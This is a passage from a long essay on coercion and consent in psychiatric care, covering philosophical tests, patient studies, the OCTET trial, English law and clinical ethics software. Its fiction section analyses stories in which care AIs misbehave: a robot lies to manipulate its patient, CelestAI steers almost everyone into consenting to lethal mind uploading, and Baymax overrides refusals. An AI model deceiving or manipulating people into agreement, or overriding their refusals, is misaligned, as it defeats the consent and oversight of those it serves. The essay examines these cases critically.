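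Now suppose Porter is innocent. The main witness has admitted lying, and the officials know this but keep him locked up. The official makes the same proposal. It is still an offer if the baseline is what would probably have happened, since Porter would have stayed in prison. But he ought to be free, so by the moral baseline it is a threat. Porter naturally prefers the moral baseline, and if he takes the injection to get out, Nozick would say that the official has coerced him.

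The philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed a different test in his book *Coercion* (1987), which drew on American court rulings about contracts, plea bargains and medical consent. Under his test, a proposal coerces someone if it is wrongful and leaves him no reasonable alternative to giving in. It is wrongful if refusing will leave him worse off than he ought to be, usually because someone will violate his rights. A threat to steal a cashier's sandwich unless she empties the till is wrongful but not coercive, because losing the sandwich is a reasonable alternative.

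The guilty Porter is not coerced under this test either, because keeping him in prison does not wrong him. The innocent Porter meets the first part of the test, and whether he meets the second depends on his circumstances. If a judge will hear his appeal on Friday and is certain to release him, he can reasonably wait. If no court will hear him, he probably has no reasonable alternative.

The second part of Wertheimer's test gives an odd result if the official demands brain surgery instead of an injection. Staying in prison then looks more reasonable, so Porter seems less coerced if he agrees. Officials should not be able to avoid coercing people by demanding more of them. The test can give sensible results when the demand is to harm somebody else. A man threatened with a beating may have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but he could still reasonably refuse to commit murder. The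 surgery, however, would harm only Porter, and he does no wrong by accepting it. The better answer is that a wrongful prison sentence is never a reasonable alternative.

A more serious difficulty is that both accounts require someone to decide whether Porter belongs in prison. Officials who sincerely think he does will regard anything they propose to him as generous. The philosopher David Zimmerman tried to avoid this by asking whether the person making the proposal is preventing the person receiving it from reaching a better situation. The state is keeping Porter in prison whether or not he is guilty, so on this view it may be coercing him in both cases.

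Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* gives an example that supports this broader use of the word. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to be coercing the gunman, though he has every right to do it. On that view, the state can justifiably coerce the guilty Porter. But Kiener notes that people who define coercion without moral terms often admit that they cannot directly explain when it invalidates consent, which a doctor needs to know before giving an injection.

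The unpleasantness of prison does not by itself make the guilty Porter's consent worthless. He has capacity, he can learn what the drug does, and nobody is threatening him with more than his sentence. But the right to stop at any time, which the Eighth Circuit gave the Iowa inmates, would protect him less than it seems to, because stopping the injections would send him back to prison.

A psychiatric patient's moral baseline depends on whether the hospital is entitled to keep her, since she is not there because she deserves it. *When Treatment Pressures Become Coercive*, an article on mental healthcare, applies Wertheimer's test to a professional who tells a patient to take her medication or she cannot leave. This is a threat if she came in voluntarily and has a right to go, but an offer if a court has committed her for six weeks and then allowed her conditional leave. If she recovered in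 the third week and the hospital no longer had grounds to hold her, the same words could become a threat.

### Pressure without a threat

Neither Nozick nor Wertheimer deals well with people who give in when nobody has threatened them. The philosopher Michael Rhodes imagined a mobster who asks a grocer to sell him a basket of apples below the market price. The mobster means no harm, but the grocer knows his reputation and agrees out of fear.

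*When Treatment Pressures Become Coercive* describes a similar case in a hospital. A man with schizophrenia has agreed to talk to a psychiatrist but wants to go home afterwards. A security guard takes him to a room with a restraint bench, like the one staff once strapped him to. The psychiatrist knows she has no legal grounds to keep him, so she only tries to persuade him to stay. He looks at the bench, then at the guard outside the door, and says he will stay. In another version, a friendly nurse waits with him in an ordinary consulting room, and the psychiatrist says exactly the same thing.

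According to the article, a proposal is coercive if the patient justifiably believes he will be worse off for refusing, whether or not this is true. A psychiatrist could then coerce someone without intending to or even knowing it. It may be clearer to keep the word "coercion" for threats and say that the man's agreement is not voluntary. Either way, the psychiatrist could help a good deal by telling him plainly that he is free to leave.

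The article cites a study of 100 people recently admitted to a South London mental hospital, in which two-thirds of the voluntary patients were unsure whether they could leave. In a different study, a patient took his pills because he thought the hospital would discharge him if he refused, and he was too ill to manage at home. He was afraid of losing care, unlike the man in the room with the bench, who feared having it forced on him.

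Patients also face pressure outside hospital. *From Coercion to Contract*, a legal essay, reports that about half of people in public mental health treatment in the United States have experienced "leverage", which means they avoided jail or hospital, or got money or housing, on condition that they kept to their treatment. The essay argues that lawyers should discuss such arrangements as contracts rather than coercion. That view suits a patient who bargains for something extra, but not one who must take a drug to keep a flat he was already entitled to.

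### When every option is bad

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a millionaire who offers to pay for life-saving treatment for a poor woman's child if she sleeps with him. The millionaire did not make the child ill and has no power over the family. Compared with the ordinary baseline, in which the child would die, his proposal is an offer rather than a threat. Feinberg still thought it was coercive, because the woman has to accept it or suffer something unbearable.

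If Feinberg is right, an offer can coerce someone while giving her a new choice. But then a surgeon who offers the only cure for a fatal disease might also seem coercive. The surgeon and the millionaire differ in what they ask for and why. "Exploitation" is a more accurate word than "coercion" for what the millionaire does, since he takes advantage of a desperate situation that he did not create.

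This matters for the guilty Porter and for sex offenders whom some states offer earlier release if they accept drugs that suppress sexual desire. An offender's consent to such a deal may be valid even if the state is wrong to offer it, for example because the drug is dangerous or the main purpose is to save money on prisons. But banning the offer does not help him, because it leaves him with only the prison sentence. Limiting what officials may ask for protects him better.

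### Asking patients how coerced they felt

Between 1992 and 1994, researchers funded by the MacArthur Foundation studied 433 admissions (293 voluntary and 140 involuntary) to two psychiatric hospitals, one in Pennsylvania and one in Virginia. They interviewed each patient within two days of admission.

Their Perceived Coercion Scale had four questions. Patients said whether their own wishes or other people's had more influence on the admission, how much control they had, whether they chose to come in or someone made them, and how free they felt to do what they wanted. The researchers weighted the answers to give a score from 0 to 5. The average was 1.75, but the scores varied widely.

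In 171 cases, the researchers also tried to establish what had happened by comparing the patient's account with those of a clinician and often a relative, and with the medical records. About half of these patients had experienced force, a show of force, threats or orders. Each of these was associated with higher scores on the scale, but persuasion, the most common kind of pressure, was not.

Legal commitment also went with higher scores, though some voluntary patients felt coerced and some committed patients did not. *Perceived Coercion Among Jail Diversion Participants in a Multisite Study* summarizes research on mental health patients as showing that respect, empathy and choice often explain feelings of coercion better than legal status does. One reason may be that legal status does not record why a patient signed the admission form. He may have signed because his doctor told him she would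 commit him otherwise.

The researchers also asked patients about "procedural justice", meaning how fairly others had treated them during admission. Patients said how much chance they had to speak, how seriously people took what they said, how fair the process was and how satisfied they were with their treatment. Those who answered more positively tended to feel less coerced. *Consumers' Perceptions of the Fairness and Effectiveness of Mandated Community Treatment* reports the conclusion that even involuntary patients may not feel very coerced if staff treat them with respect and let them express their preferences.

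This is good advice for doctors, since listening to a patient takes little effort and he may have something useful to say. The evidence that listening reduces the feeling of coercion is weaker, because these studies only compared patients' answers. A patient who wanted to come into hospital might say that the process was fair and that he felt free for that reason alone.

The scale also cannot settle whether anyone has actually coerced a patient. A man with appendicitis might say he had little control over going into hospital, though nobody pressed him. A committed patient with kind nurses might feel free even though the ward door is locked. Jack Williamson's humanoids would probably score very well on courtesy, even though they coerce people. A low score means staff have spared the patient some distress, which is worth doing, but it does not mean he consented.

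### Do patients say thank you?

In the 1970s the psychiatrist Alan Stone defended some compulsory treatment with what he called the "thank you" theory, that patients will later be grateful to doctors who ignored their refusals. The MacArthur researchers tested this by interviewing patients again some weeks after they left hospital. Gardner and colleagues reported the results in *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (1999).

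Of 64 patients who had said at admission that they did not need to be in hospital, 33 later said that they had needed it. Only 9 of the 198 who had said they needed to be there changed their minds the other way. But when the patients looked back, they felt just as coerced as before and no more positive about having been admitted.

The patients' later approval is better evidence than Sledge's in *With Folded Hands*, because hospital treatment evidently did not make everyone approve. Among the patients who had been committed and had denied needing to be in hospital, 61 per cent still denied it afterwards. The interviewers were not hospital staff, and the patients were at home and under no legal order, so they had less reason to pretend. But the researchers could reinterview only 62 per cent of the original group, and few patients changed their minds.

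Among patients who had denied needing hospital, 44 per cent of those who felt coerced later agreed that they had needed it, compared with 72 per cent of the others. Coercion may have made patients less willing to agree, or staff may have had to press hardest on those who were surest that they were well. Some of these patients may also have been right that they did not need hospital.

Wertheimer thought that a patient's later approval could show that doctors were right not to give a refusal too much weight, but that it did not cancel the refusal. That seems a fair reading of these results, which give some support to doctors who override a refusal in a crisis. But about half of the patients who objected never came to agree, and a doctor cannot know in advance which patients will later agree.

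Feeling coerced may do harm later. In another MacArthur study, of 905 psychiatric inpatients, those who had felt coerced at admission were more likely to attempt suicide after discharge, even after the researchers allowed for other known risks. These patients may still have been more severely ill in ways the researchers did not measure. Coleman (2024), in *Holding the Guardrails on Involuntary Commitment*, describes a study in which many young people said that commitment had made them unwilling to tell anyone about suicidal feelings. Committing a patient to keep her safe may therefore make it harder for doctors to learn when she is next in danger.

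### A trial of compulsion

In November 2008 England and Wales introduced community treatment orders for people leaving hospital after compulsory psychiatric treatment. A doctor can make taking medication a condition of the order and can recall the patient to hospital for up to 72 hours, but nobody may inject the patient by force at home. Patients therefore have to take the treatment or risk detention. The main purpose of the orders was to help "revolving door" patients, who stop their medication after discharge, relapse and are readmitted.

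Burns, Rugkåsa and colleagues (2013), in *Community treatment orders for patients with psychosis (OCTET)*, tested whether the orders worked. They recruited patients with psychosis whom doctors had detained in hospital and now thought suitable for supervision outside it. They randomly assigned the 336 patients to either an order or Section 17 leave, an older arrangement that lets detained patients go home for a short time while remaining liable to recall. Three immediately dropped out or were found ineligible, leaving 166 in the order group and 167 in the leave group.

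Patients on orders spent a median of 183 days under their initial supervision outside hospital, compared with 8 days for those on leave. Within a year, 59 patients on orders and 60 on leave were readmitted, 36 per cent of each group. The two groups also had similar symptoms and ability to manage daily life.

The estimated relative risk of readmission was 1.0, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.33. The result is compatible with the orders doing anything from cutting readmissions by a quarter to raising them by a third. Burns and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a fall from 48 to 32 per cent, a relative risk of about 0.67. The results make an effect that large unlikely, but a smaller benefit is possible.

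Two earlier American trials, in North Carolina and New York City, had also found no overall difference in readmissions. In a second analysis of the North Carolina data, patients whose orders lasted more than 180 days and who saw staff more than three times a month had fewer readmissions than voluntary patients. But the researchers had not assigned the length of the orders at random, so those patients may have differed from the others from the start. The frequent appointments may also have helped them more than the compulsion did.

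Tom Burns, who led the English trial, had supported community treatment orders for about twenty years. The National Elf Service's research summary *community treatment orders fail to reduce psychiatric readmissions for people with psychosis* quotes him as saying, "I've had to change my mind." *Community treatment orders still don’t work at 36 months*, also from the National Elf Service, reports that a three-year follow-up still found no reduction in readmissions.

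### Objections to the trial

The Treatment Advocacy Center (2021), an American group that campaigns for court-ordered outpatient treatment, objects that OCTET compared two kinds of compulsion, neither of which resembles the American system. It argues that the trial therefore cannot show whether compulsion is better than voluntary care. The objection is partly right, because patients on leave were also liable to recall. But most of them were on leave only briefly, and over the year they spent a median of 102 days under any form of compulsion, compared with 255 for the others. If compulsion itself prevented relapse, a difference that large should probably have had some effect.

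The two groups also became mixed, which would tend to hide a real difference between them. Forty patients in the leave group moved to orders, and 35 in the order group never received one, because the law required doctors to make each later decision freely. Leaving these patients out did not change the result, but the groups that remained were no longer purely random.

Curtis (2014) argued in *OCTET does not demonstrate a lack of effectiveness for community treatment orders* that the trial had studied the wrong patients and that their psychiatrists probably did not use the orders assertively. In *Recall of patients on community treatment orders over three years*, Rugkåsa, Yeeles and colleagues (2016) followed 198 of the patients and found that doctors had recalled 40 per cent of them to hospital. This shows that doctors used the power, but not that they used it early enough.

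Curtis's point about the patients is harder to answer, because people could join the trial only if they had capacity and consented. Of the 442 people assessed, 91 refused. Doctors also put some obvious candidates on orders without entering them in the trial, especially when families felt strongly about it. The trial of compulsion therefore left out some of the people most likely to refuse treatment, and the ethical rules that protected them make this hard to fix.

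Studies without random assignment have suggested some narrower benefits. *The epistemic challenges of CTOs*, a commentary on the trial, lists shorter hospital stays for some patients, more contact with staff and possibly fewer deaths from preventable physical illness. Fewer deaths would matter more than fewer readmissions, if the effect is real. But doctors choose who goes on an order, and may choose patients who were likely to do better or worse anyway.

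None of these trials tested emergency detention, since every patient in OCTET had already been through it. Coleman accepts that commitment may help in an immediately life-threatening crisis but finds no evidence that the benefit lasts. He quotes a 2022 systematic review that found no trend towards improvement after compulsory hospitalisation and could not rule out that patients followed their treatment less closely afterwards.

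Doctors did not issue fewer orders in response to the evidence. They issued about 4,000 a year before the trial's results came out, and *Community treatment orders and associations with readmission rates*, a 2020 study, puts the annual number at around 5,000.

### The law in 2026

Doctors in England may still detain people for mental disorder and treat them without consent, including some who have capacity and refuse. Parliament reformed this law in the Mental Health Act 2025, which ministers plan to bring into force in stages over about ten years. The reforms will require a risk of serious harm before detention and a reasonable prospect that treatment will help. Doctors will also need a compelling reason to give medication to a detained patient who has capacity and refuses it. Community treatment orders will remain, with stricter conditions.

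The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which Britain ratified in 2009, provides that a disability can never justify taking away someone's liberty. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention concluded that states must end forced psychiatric treatment and stop letting others decide for people because they lack capacity. The committee's interpretations do not bind courts, and in the same year another UN body, the Human Rights Committee, accepted that states may detain people with mental illness as a last resort. Nearly every country that has ratified the convention still allows compulsory treatment.

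If the disability committee is right, every psychiatric patient ought to be free to leave. The moral baseline would then be the same for committed and voluntary patients, and "take your medication or you cannot leave" would always be a threat. Supporters point out that the law lets Harris refuse an antibiotic that would save his life, but does not let a psychiatric patient with equal capacity refuse a drug for psychosis. This is a strong objection to overriding people who have capacity, and the English reforms only partly answer it.

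It is less convincing for people who lack capacity. Suppose a woman in a psychotic episode stops eating because she believes her family is poisoning her food. The committee would have others support her in deciding and, if they could not find out what she wanted, act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences. But she is saying clearly that she will not eat, and when she was well she may have said just as clearly that she wanted treatment if this happened again. Richter and Steinert examined the arguments for abolishing and for keeping coercion in psychiatry and found the two sides often diametrically opposed. Here they would have to agree on which of her two statements expresses her will, and forcing her to eat because of the earlier one would still be compulsion.

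## 2005 to 2025: care machines that meet a refusal, in programs and in stories

From about 2005, a few researchers wrote programs to advise doctors and nurses whose patients refuse treatment. These programs needed a rule for refusals that a clinician could judge case by case. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006), by two computer scientists and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, describes one of the first, MedEthEx.

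### Scoring a refusal

The team had already written a program called Jeremy, named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. The user estimates how pleasant an action will be for each person, from +2 to −2, and how likely that is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the results. For Harris, the antibiotic might score 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and going without it −1.6. His refusal would affect the score only if unwanted treatment made him less happy.

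MedEthEx deals with a single situation, in which a competent adult has rejected the treatment that a health worker recommends. The health worker can try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision. The user gives each action separate scores for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy.

On the first two duties, +2 means the action will probably prevent severe harm or greatly improve the patient's life, and −2 means it will probably do the opposite. On autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting the patient's decision scores +2 if the worker thinks it is fully autonomous and +1 if she thinks it is not. The general scale goes down to −2, but MedEthEx never gives that score for autonomy because forcing treatment on the patient is not one of its options.

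A patient's decision is fully autonomous if he understands his situation well enough and is free enough from both outside pressure, including lack of money, and inner constraints, such as pain, the effects of drugs, irrational fears, or values that will probably change.

In one case, a patient will probably die of an infection unless he takes an antibiotic that is almost certain to cure it. He refuses because of long-standing religious beliefs. If he refused the same drug out of an irrational fear of medicine, only one score would change:

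| Reason for refusing | Action | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Religious belief | Accept | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Irrational fear | Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Irrational fear | Accept | −2 | −2 | +1 |

MedEthEx's advice is to accept the religious refusal and to try again with the frightened patient.

The program learned this rule from a few cases. An ethicist entered the scores for each case and marked the right action, and the program searched for a rule that gave all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. Besides the religious patient, the cases included a man who refused a drug because he believed false rumours about it. The drug would only have eased the symptoms of a virus, and the ethicist marked "accept" as the right action. The ethicist marked "try again" for two other men. One had incurable cancer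 but had convinced himself that he was healthy, and he refused chemotherapy that would have given him a few more months. The other had a large growth on his face and refused safe surgery because he was resigned to being an outcast, which his doctor attributed to depression.

A refusal is either fully autonomous or not, and the harm and the lost benefit can each be nil, moderate or severe, which makes eighteen possible cases. One version of the program learned from four cases and another from five, and the rule covered all eighteen. Under the rule, the worker should challenge a refusal only if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to some harm or a severe loss of benefit. The worker should therefore accept the refusal in all nine fully autonomous cases and challenge it in seven of the other nine.

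Anderson and colleagues say that giving each duty a fixed weight would not work, and a short calculation shows why. Let *n*, *b* and *a* be the weights on avoiding harm, doing good and autonomy. Trying again has to score higher in the cancer case, where it is 2 points ahead on each of the first two duties and 2 behind on autonomy, so 2*n* + 2*b* > 2*a*. Accepting the refusal has to score higher in the religious case, so 3*a* > 4*n* + 4*b*. The first condition requires *n* + *b* to be larger than *a*, and the second requires it to be smaller than three-quarters of *a*, so no positive weights can meet both. A fully autonomous refusal therefore decides the case, however much good the treatment would do.

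### Who sets the scores?

The two antibiotic cases differ by one point, which the health worker assigns by deciding whether the patient's reason is a fear or a belief. A worker who shared the view that Lewis feared, that religion is a neurosis, might give both patients +1. The word "long-standing" also matters, because a man who converted last month might hold the same belief just as firmly, but the worker could say that his values will probably change.

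MedEthEx asks questions that ethicists wrote and turns the answers into scores, but a person still has to answer the questions. The answers counted as right came from two philosophers, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the project's own ethicist. The rule's answers match theirs in all eighteen cases, which doesn't show whether theirs are right.

A wrong score does little damage here because, at worst, it leads to another conversation. If the same score controlled Harris's pump, a mistake about his reasons would put a drug into his arm.

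Repeated conversations can become pressure, however, and the program does not count how often the worker has already tried. If the patient refuses for the tenth time and nothing else has changed, the program produces the same scores and the same advice. Under its definition, pressure from other people makes a decision less autonomous, so a worker who keeps trying could make the refusal less autonomous and thereby justify another attempt.

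### Reminders and reports

Michael and Susan Anderson next put a similar rule into Nao, a small humanoid robot made by a French company. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) explains that the robot brings patients their medicine and reminds them to take it. An overseer, usually a doctor, enters the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could do and how long that harm would take to develop. The overseer also enters how much good the drug should do and how soon the patient would lose that benefit.

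The robot recalculates its scores as time passes and reminds the patient once its rule favours reminding him over leaving him alone. It emails the doctor only if the patient could come to harm or lose a considerable benefit. In an example from the trade news site AZoRobotics, the patient can refuse a painkiller without the robot pressing him. If he cannot do without the drug, the robot may insist or report him.

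The printed version of the robot's rule omits the requirement that a refusal be less than fully autonomous before the robot challenges it. Under this version, the robot challenges a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely reduce the patient's welfare. The magazine may only have shortened the rule, but the robot could hardly apply the missing requirement anyway, because the information the doctor enters does not include the patient's reasons. Nao might therefore remind the religious man several times and then email his doctor, even though MedEthEx would accept his refusal.

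Reporting that a patient has stopped taking a heart drug does not force him to take it, and a doctor who learns of it may be able to help him. But a report can affect the patient even if he ignores it, whereas he can ignore a reminder without consequence, much as Schwitzgebel's parolees could ignore a tone. The effect depends on who reads the report. A family doctor might telephone, while a care home might decide that he needs closer supervision. The obvious remedy is to ask the patient, when the robot arrives, what it may report and to whom.

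People also seem to care who owns the robot. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) is based on a poll in which most respondents thought the robot should at least sometimes fetch unhealthy things for a patient who owned it, but fewer than half thought so if someone else owned it.

### METHAD and the competent refuser

MedEthEx could advise only on whether to keep talking to the patient. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes a more ambitious program, METHAD, which advises on whether to treat.

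The user answers twenty questions on matters such as the patient's capacity, his willingness to take risks and the treatment's likely effect on his life expectancy. The answers become numbers in a network of 21 linked points, three of which stand for doing good, avoiding harm and autonomy. Each point adds up the numbers that reach it, giving some links more weight than others, and passes on the result. The program repeats this until the numbers stop changing, and the final number falls between 0 (strongly against the treatment) and 1 (strongly for it).

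The program set the weights by starting with random guesses, then repeatedly keeping the best and combining them to make better ones. The best guesses were those that came closest to human ethicists' answers in 69 cases. Most of these answers came from textbooks. For the rest, the team's ethicists entered what they thought a hospital ethics committee would decide.

At first METHAD did badly with competent patients who refused very beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood. Its results were 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists' answers. The team counted 0.5 or more as advice to treat, so if the ethicists' answer was 0, METHAD could have advised treating a patient who had refused. In many of the training cases, the decision was to treat when the benefit was large and the side effects were few, and the program had not learned that a refusal could outweigh the benefit.

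Meier and colleagues reduced the error by adding variations of these cases in which autonomy decided the outcome. In their published example, the number rises sharply because the treatment would save the patient's life, then falls once the calculation includes his capacity, and METHAD advises against treating him.

Correcting METHAD with extra cases protects a refusal less securely than MedEthEx's rule does. The cases can give autonomy more weight, but METHAD still adds it to the other factors, and nothing in the design guarantees that a lucid refusal will always outweigh them. A hospital could get that guarantee without METHAD by first checking whether the patient has capacity and accepting his refusal if he does.

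METHAD agreed with the ethicists 75 per cent of the time on cases it had not trained on, and 92 per cent of the time when those cases involved refusals of treatment. It agreed only 27 per cent of the time on mental health cases, where the law is most willing to override refusals. The whole collection had only three such cases, so this figure is very weak evidence. Meier and colleagues did not intend anyone to use METHAD without supervision.

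### Predicting what a patient would choose

If Harris becomes delirious, his doctors can no longer ask him for a decision. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* reports that a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack capacity when they face important medical decisions. A relative then often tries to choose as the patient would have, but studies suggest that relatives frequently guess wrong.

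The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a computer program called a Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would ask many people what treatment they would want in various situations, and the program would use a patient's age, sex and other characteristics to predict his answer. Critics objected that this would not respect the patient's autonomy even if the predictions were accurate. Harris may have had his own reasons for refusing the antibiotic, even if most men his age would want it.

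Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a version meant to meet this objection. They would train a language model on the patient's data, such as his emails and medical records, to make a "digital psychological twin". Relatives and doctors could then ask it what he would have wanted.

They have not finished a prototype, but other researchers have built a predictor by different methods. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes one that used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The best average accuracy was 70.6 per cent, and all three versions did better than people's own partners.

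Predicting a patient's wishes more accurately than a husband or wife is impressive, but the accuracy figure is easy to overrate because the question has only two answers. If 65 per cent of people wanted resuscitation, a program that always answered yes would be right 65 per cent of the time without using any information about the patient. The predictor is also wrong about roughly three people in ten. Acting on those mistakes would mean reviving some people who did not want it and letting others die who wanted to be revived.

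Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalised predictor cannot do what its supporters want. If Harris once wrote to his sister that he would never take antibiotics, the family should read that message, its date and whatever he was replying to. Training a model on the message strips out this context, so a joke counts as much as a serious remark. If he never wrote anything relevant, the model will fill the gap with patterns from other people's writing, in Harris's style, and the family could easily mistake the result for his opinion. Marchegiani would prefer software that searches for relevant statements and shows them word for word.

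The argument is strong at both extremes but weaker in between. Harris may have left forty remarks about doctors, pain and his father's death, none of which settles the question, and a model might combine them better than a tired relative could. Earp and colleagues accept that this needs testing, and propose asking competent people what they would want and comparing their answers with the predictions of models and relatives. Even if the model does better, the family could use the original messages to check its conclusion, so a hospital would do well to have both the model and the messages.

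Even a very accurate prediction is only evidence of what a patient would choose, and it does not amount to his permission. This matters most if the patient is still refusing. Harris said no while he was lucid. If a model trained on his emails gave a 70 per cent chance that he would say yes, the natural conclusion would be that the less likely outcome had occurred, but a doctor who wanted to treat him might decide that his refusal was out of character. Using a predictor only for patients who lack capacity would prevent this, as long as the prediction was not used to judge their capacity.

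So far the danger is hypothetical. According to *Patient preference predictors revisited*, no hospital or clinic had yet adopted a predictor eighteen years after the original proposal.

### Language models and physicians

Doctors can now ask a chatbot about ethical questions. In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu (2025) gave 44 invented cases, each ending in a yes-or-no question, to three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5) and five physicians. Seven cases concerned refusals of treatment, and others dealt with capacity, consent and confidentiality. In one case, a 79-year-old man with a history of heart attack has chest pain, and his wife calls an ambulance. He is in distress but knows who and where he is, and he refuses all help. The question is whether the crew should take him to hospital.

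GPT-4o agreed with the majority of the physicians in 27 cases, Llama in 26 and Gemini in 22. Gemini's result was no better than chance. The models agreed with one another about as much as the physicians agreed with each other, so the models probably shared some way of answering that the physicians did not.

Mugu then reworded the prompts until no further improvement was possible, and agreement rose to between 38 and 40 of the 44 cases. But these were the same cases as before, so the result does not show that the reworded prompts would work on new ones.

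One example also shows how much a question's wording can hint at the answer. A nine-year-old girl breaks her elbow at school, and a teacher takes her to hospital. Asked whether the surgeon could go ahead with a non-urgent operation, Gemini answered yes, because it was in her best interest. It answered no when asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority". The model could evidently take parental consent into account, but it did so only when the question mentioned consent. A hurried doctor thinking only about the elbow would probably ask the first question.

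The study does not give separate results for refusals, and the models are now well out of date. In *MedConstBench* (2026), a newer test, a panel of language models scores other models' answers from 0 to 2 on criteria such as respect for informed consent. People still write the criteria, but the panel does the scoring that MedEthEx left to an ethicist or a nurse.

### A lie about cheeseburgers

All these programs give advice, and a person decides what to do with it. In three stories from the same years, a machine deals directly with the patient and needs him to agree to something.

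In the film *Robot & Frank* (2012), Frank is a retired burglar who is losing his memory. His son brings him a care robot, which Frank does not want. It cooks him healthy food and tries to interest him in gardening. When Frank resists, the robot tells him that if he dies from eating cheeseburgers, it will have failed and will go back to the warehouse to have its memory wiped. Frank gives in. Later the robot admits that it does not care about its memory and said this only to coerce him.

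"Manipulate" would be the better word, since the robot gets Frank's agreement by making him feel sorry for it, without threatening him. MedEthEx's scores would not reflect the difference. The program has no score for honesty, so trying again to change the patient's mind scores −1 on autonomy whether the health worker explains the risks or makes something up.

The robot has a fair defence, since the lie is small and the diet is good for Frank. People who care for patients with severe dementia also often tell them comforting untruths, but Frank's dementia is not severe. He is soon planning burglaries with the robot, which goes along with them because the planning keeps his mind active. If he can plan a burglary, he can understand the reasons for changing his diet. The robot could have told him truthfully that his son might move him into a home if his health got worse.

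The lie also hurts Frank later, in a way the robot did not foresee. The robot's memory comes to hold the evidence of his burglaries, and the robot urges him to erase that memory. The sympathy it had used to get him to eat vegetables now makes him miserable, because he thinks of the robot as a friend and can hardly bear to do it.

### An AI that needs a yes

*Friendship Is Optimal* (2012) is a novella by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*. A programmer, Hanna, builds an artificial intelligence called CelestAI to run an online game, and gives it the goal of satisfying people's values "through friendship and ponies". CelestAI concludes that the best way to do this is to copy people's minds into the game, which destroys their brains. Hanna has forbidden it to copy anyone without their consent.

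This rule is much stronger than anything in *With Folded Hands*, where the humanoids stop asking once they have enough power. CelestAI always asks and copies only people who agree, but nearly everyone eventually does. It has watched people play for thousands of hours and knows what each of them is lonely for or afraid of, so it can choose the argument, the moment and the friend who will deliver it. As more people leave, towns empty and services fail, which gives those who remain less reason to stay.

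CelestAI does not need to threaten anyone. Its proposal is an offer under Robert Nozick's definition, because a person who refuses is no worse off than if CelestAI had said nothing that day. But he is much worse off than if CelestAI had never made any offers, since its earlier successes have emptied his town. A baseline set on the day of the proposal omits that loss, so a fairer one would start before CelestAI's first offer.

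Hanna's rule required CelestAI to get people's consent but did not limit how it could do so. CelestAI can get a yes from almost anyone, so, as with the humanoids' contented patients, a yes is almost no evidence that leaving is good for the person who gives it. A defender could rightly say that the people in the game are happy and that good doctors also choose their words to suit the patient. But a doctor may learn from a patient's reasons and change her advice, while CelestAI takes what Strawson called the objective attitude and only looks for a way round those reasons.

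### "I am satisfied with my care"

Baymax, the inflatable nurse in Disney's *Big Hero 6* (2014), switches on without asking when he hears someone in pain, but he cannot switch off until the patient agrees by saying, "I am satisfied with my care." His inventor, Tadashi, dies in a fire and leaves him to his fourteen-year-old brother, Hiro.

Baymax is gentle, but he doesn't reliably accept a refusal. When Hiro tells Baymax not to scan him, Baymax announces that the scan is complete. He decides that Hiro is grieving and contacts Hiro's friends, because the medical advice he has downloaded recommends company. This helps Hiro a great deal, and many adults would do the same for a bereaved boy. Nao does much the same when it emails the doctor, except that Baymax tells the patient's friends.

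Hiro soon exploits Baymax's duty to heal him by saying that catching the man he blames for the fire would make him feel better, and Baymax accepts this as treatment. When they find the man, Hiro takes out the chip that holds Baymax's medical programming and orders Baymax to kill him. Baymax obeys until one of Hiro's friends puts the chip back. When Hiro later tries to remove it again, Baymax refuses to let him. Mill's harm principle allows Baymax to refuse, even though Hiro is his patient, because he is refusing to harm somebody else.

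The sentence that ends Baymax's care, "I am satisfied with my care," gives Hiro a kind of right to withdraw. It works well in one respect, because he can use it at any time and Baymax does not argue. But it also requires him to say that the care was good, so a patient who thinks Baymax is harming him has to lie to make him stop. After *Knecht v. Gillman*, the Iowa inmates could stop their injections without having to approve of the treatment.

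Near the end of *Big Hero 6*, Baymax can get Hiro and an unconscious woman to safety only by staying behind. He can't deactivate until his patient says "I am satisfied with my care," so he asks Hiro to say it. Hiro does, in tears. He knows what the words will do and chooses to say them, so they work well enough as permission, though they plainly don't describe how he feels. A hospital that used the same switch would record every patient whose care had ended as satisfied, whether or not they were.

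## 2008 to 2018: the God Machine and compulsory moral correction

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that humanity as a whole might need treatment, because people's morals had not kept pace with their weapons. They proposed moral enhancement, which means making people better at judging what is right or more motivated to do it. They thought drugs, brain stimulation or genetic changes might one day succeed where education had failed. In the dispute that followed, they imagined a computer called the God Machine, which prevents murders by changing the minds of people about to commit them.

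### Why the treatment might be compulsory

Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Moral enhancement, freedom and the God Machine*, argue that people evolved to care mainly about those near them and about the near future, because for most of their history they lived in small groups with simple tools. They now live in societies of millions and have nuclear and biological weapons, but their moral psychology has hardly changed. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, also argue that harming people is easier than helping them. For example, a driver can kill ten pedestrians in a few seconds but may never get the chance to save ten.

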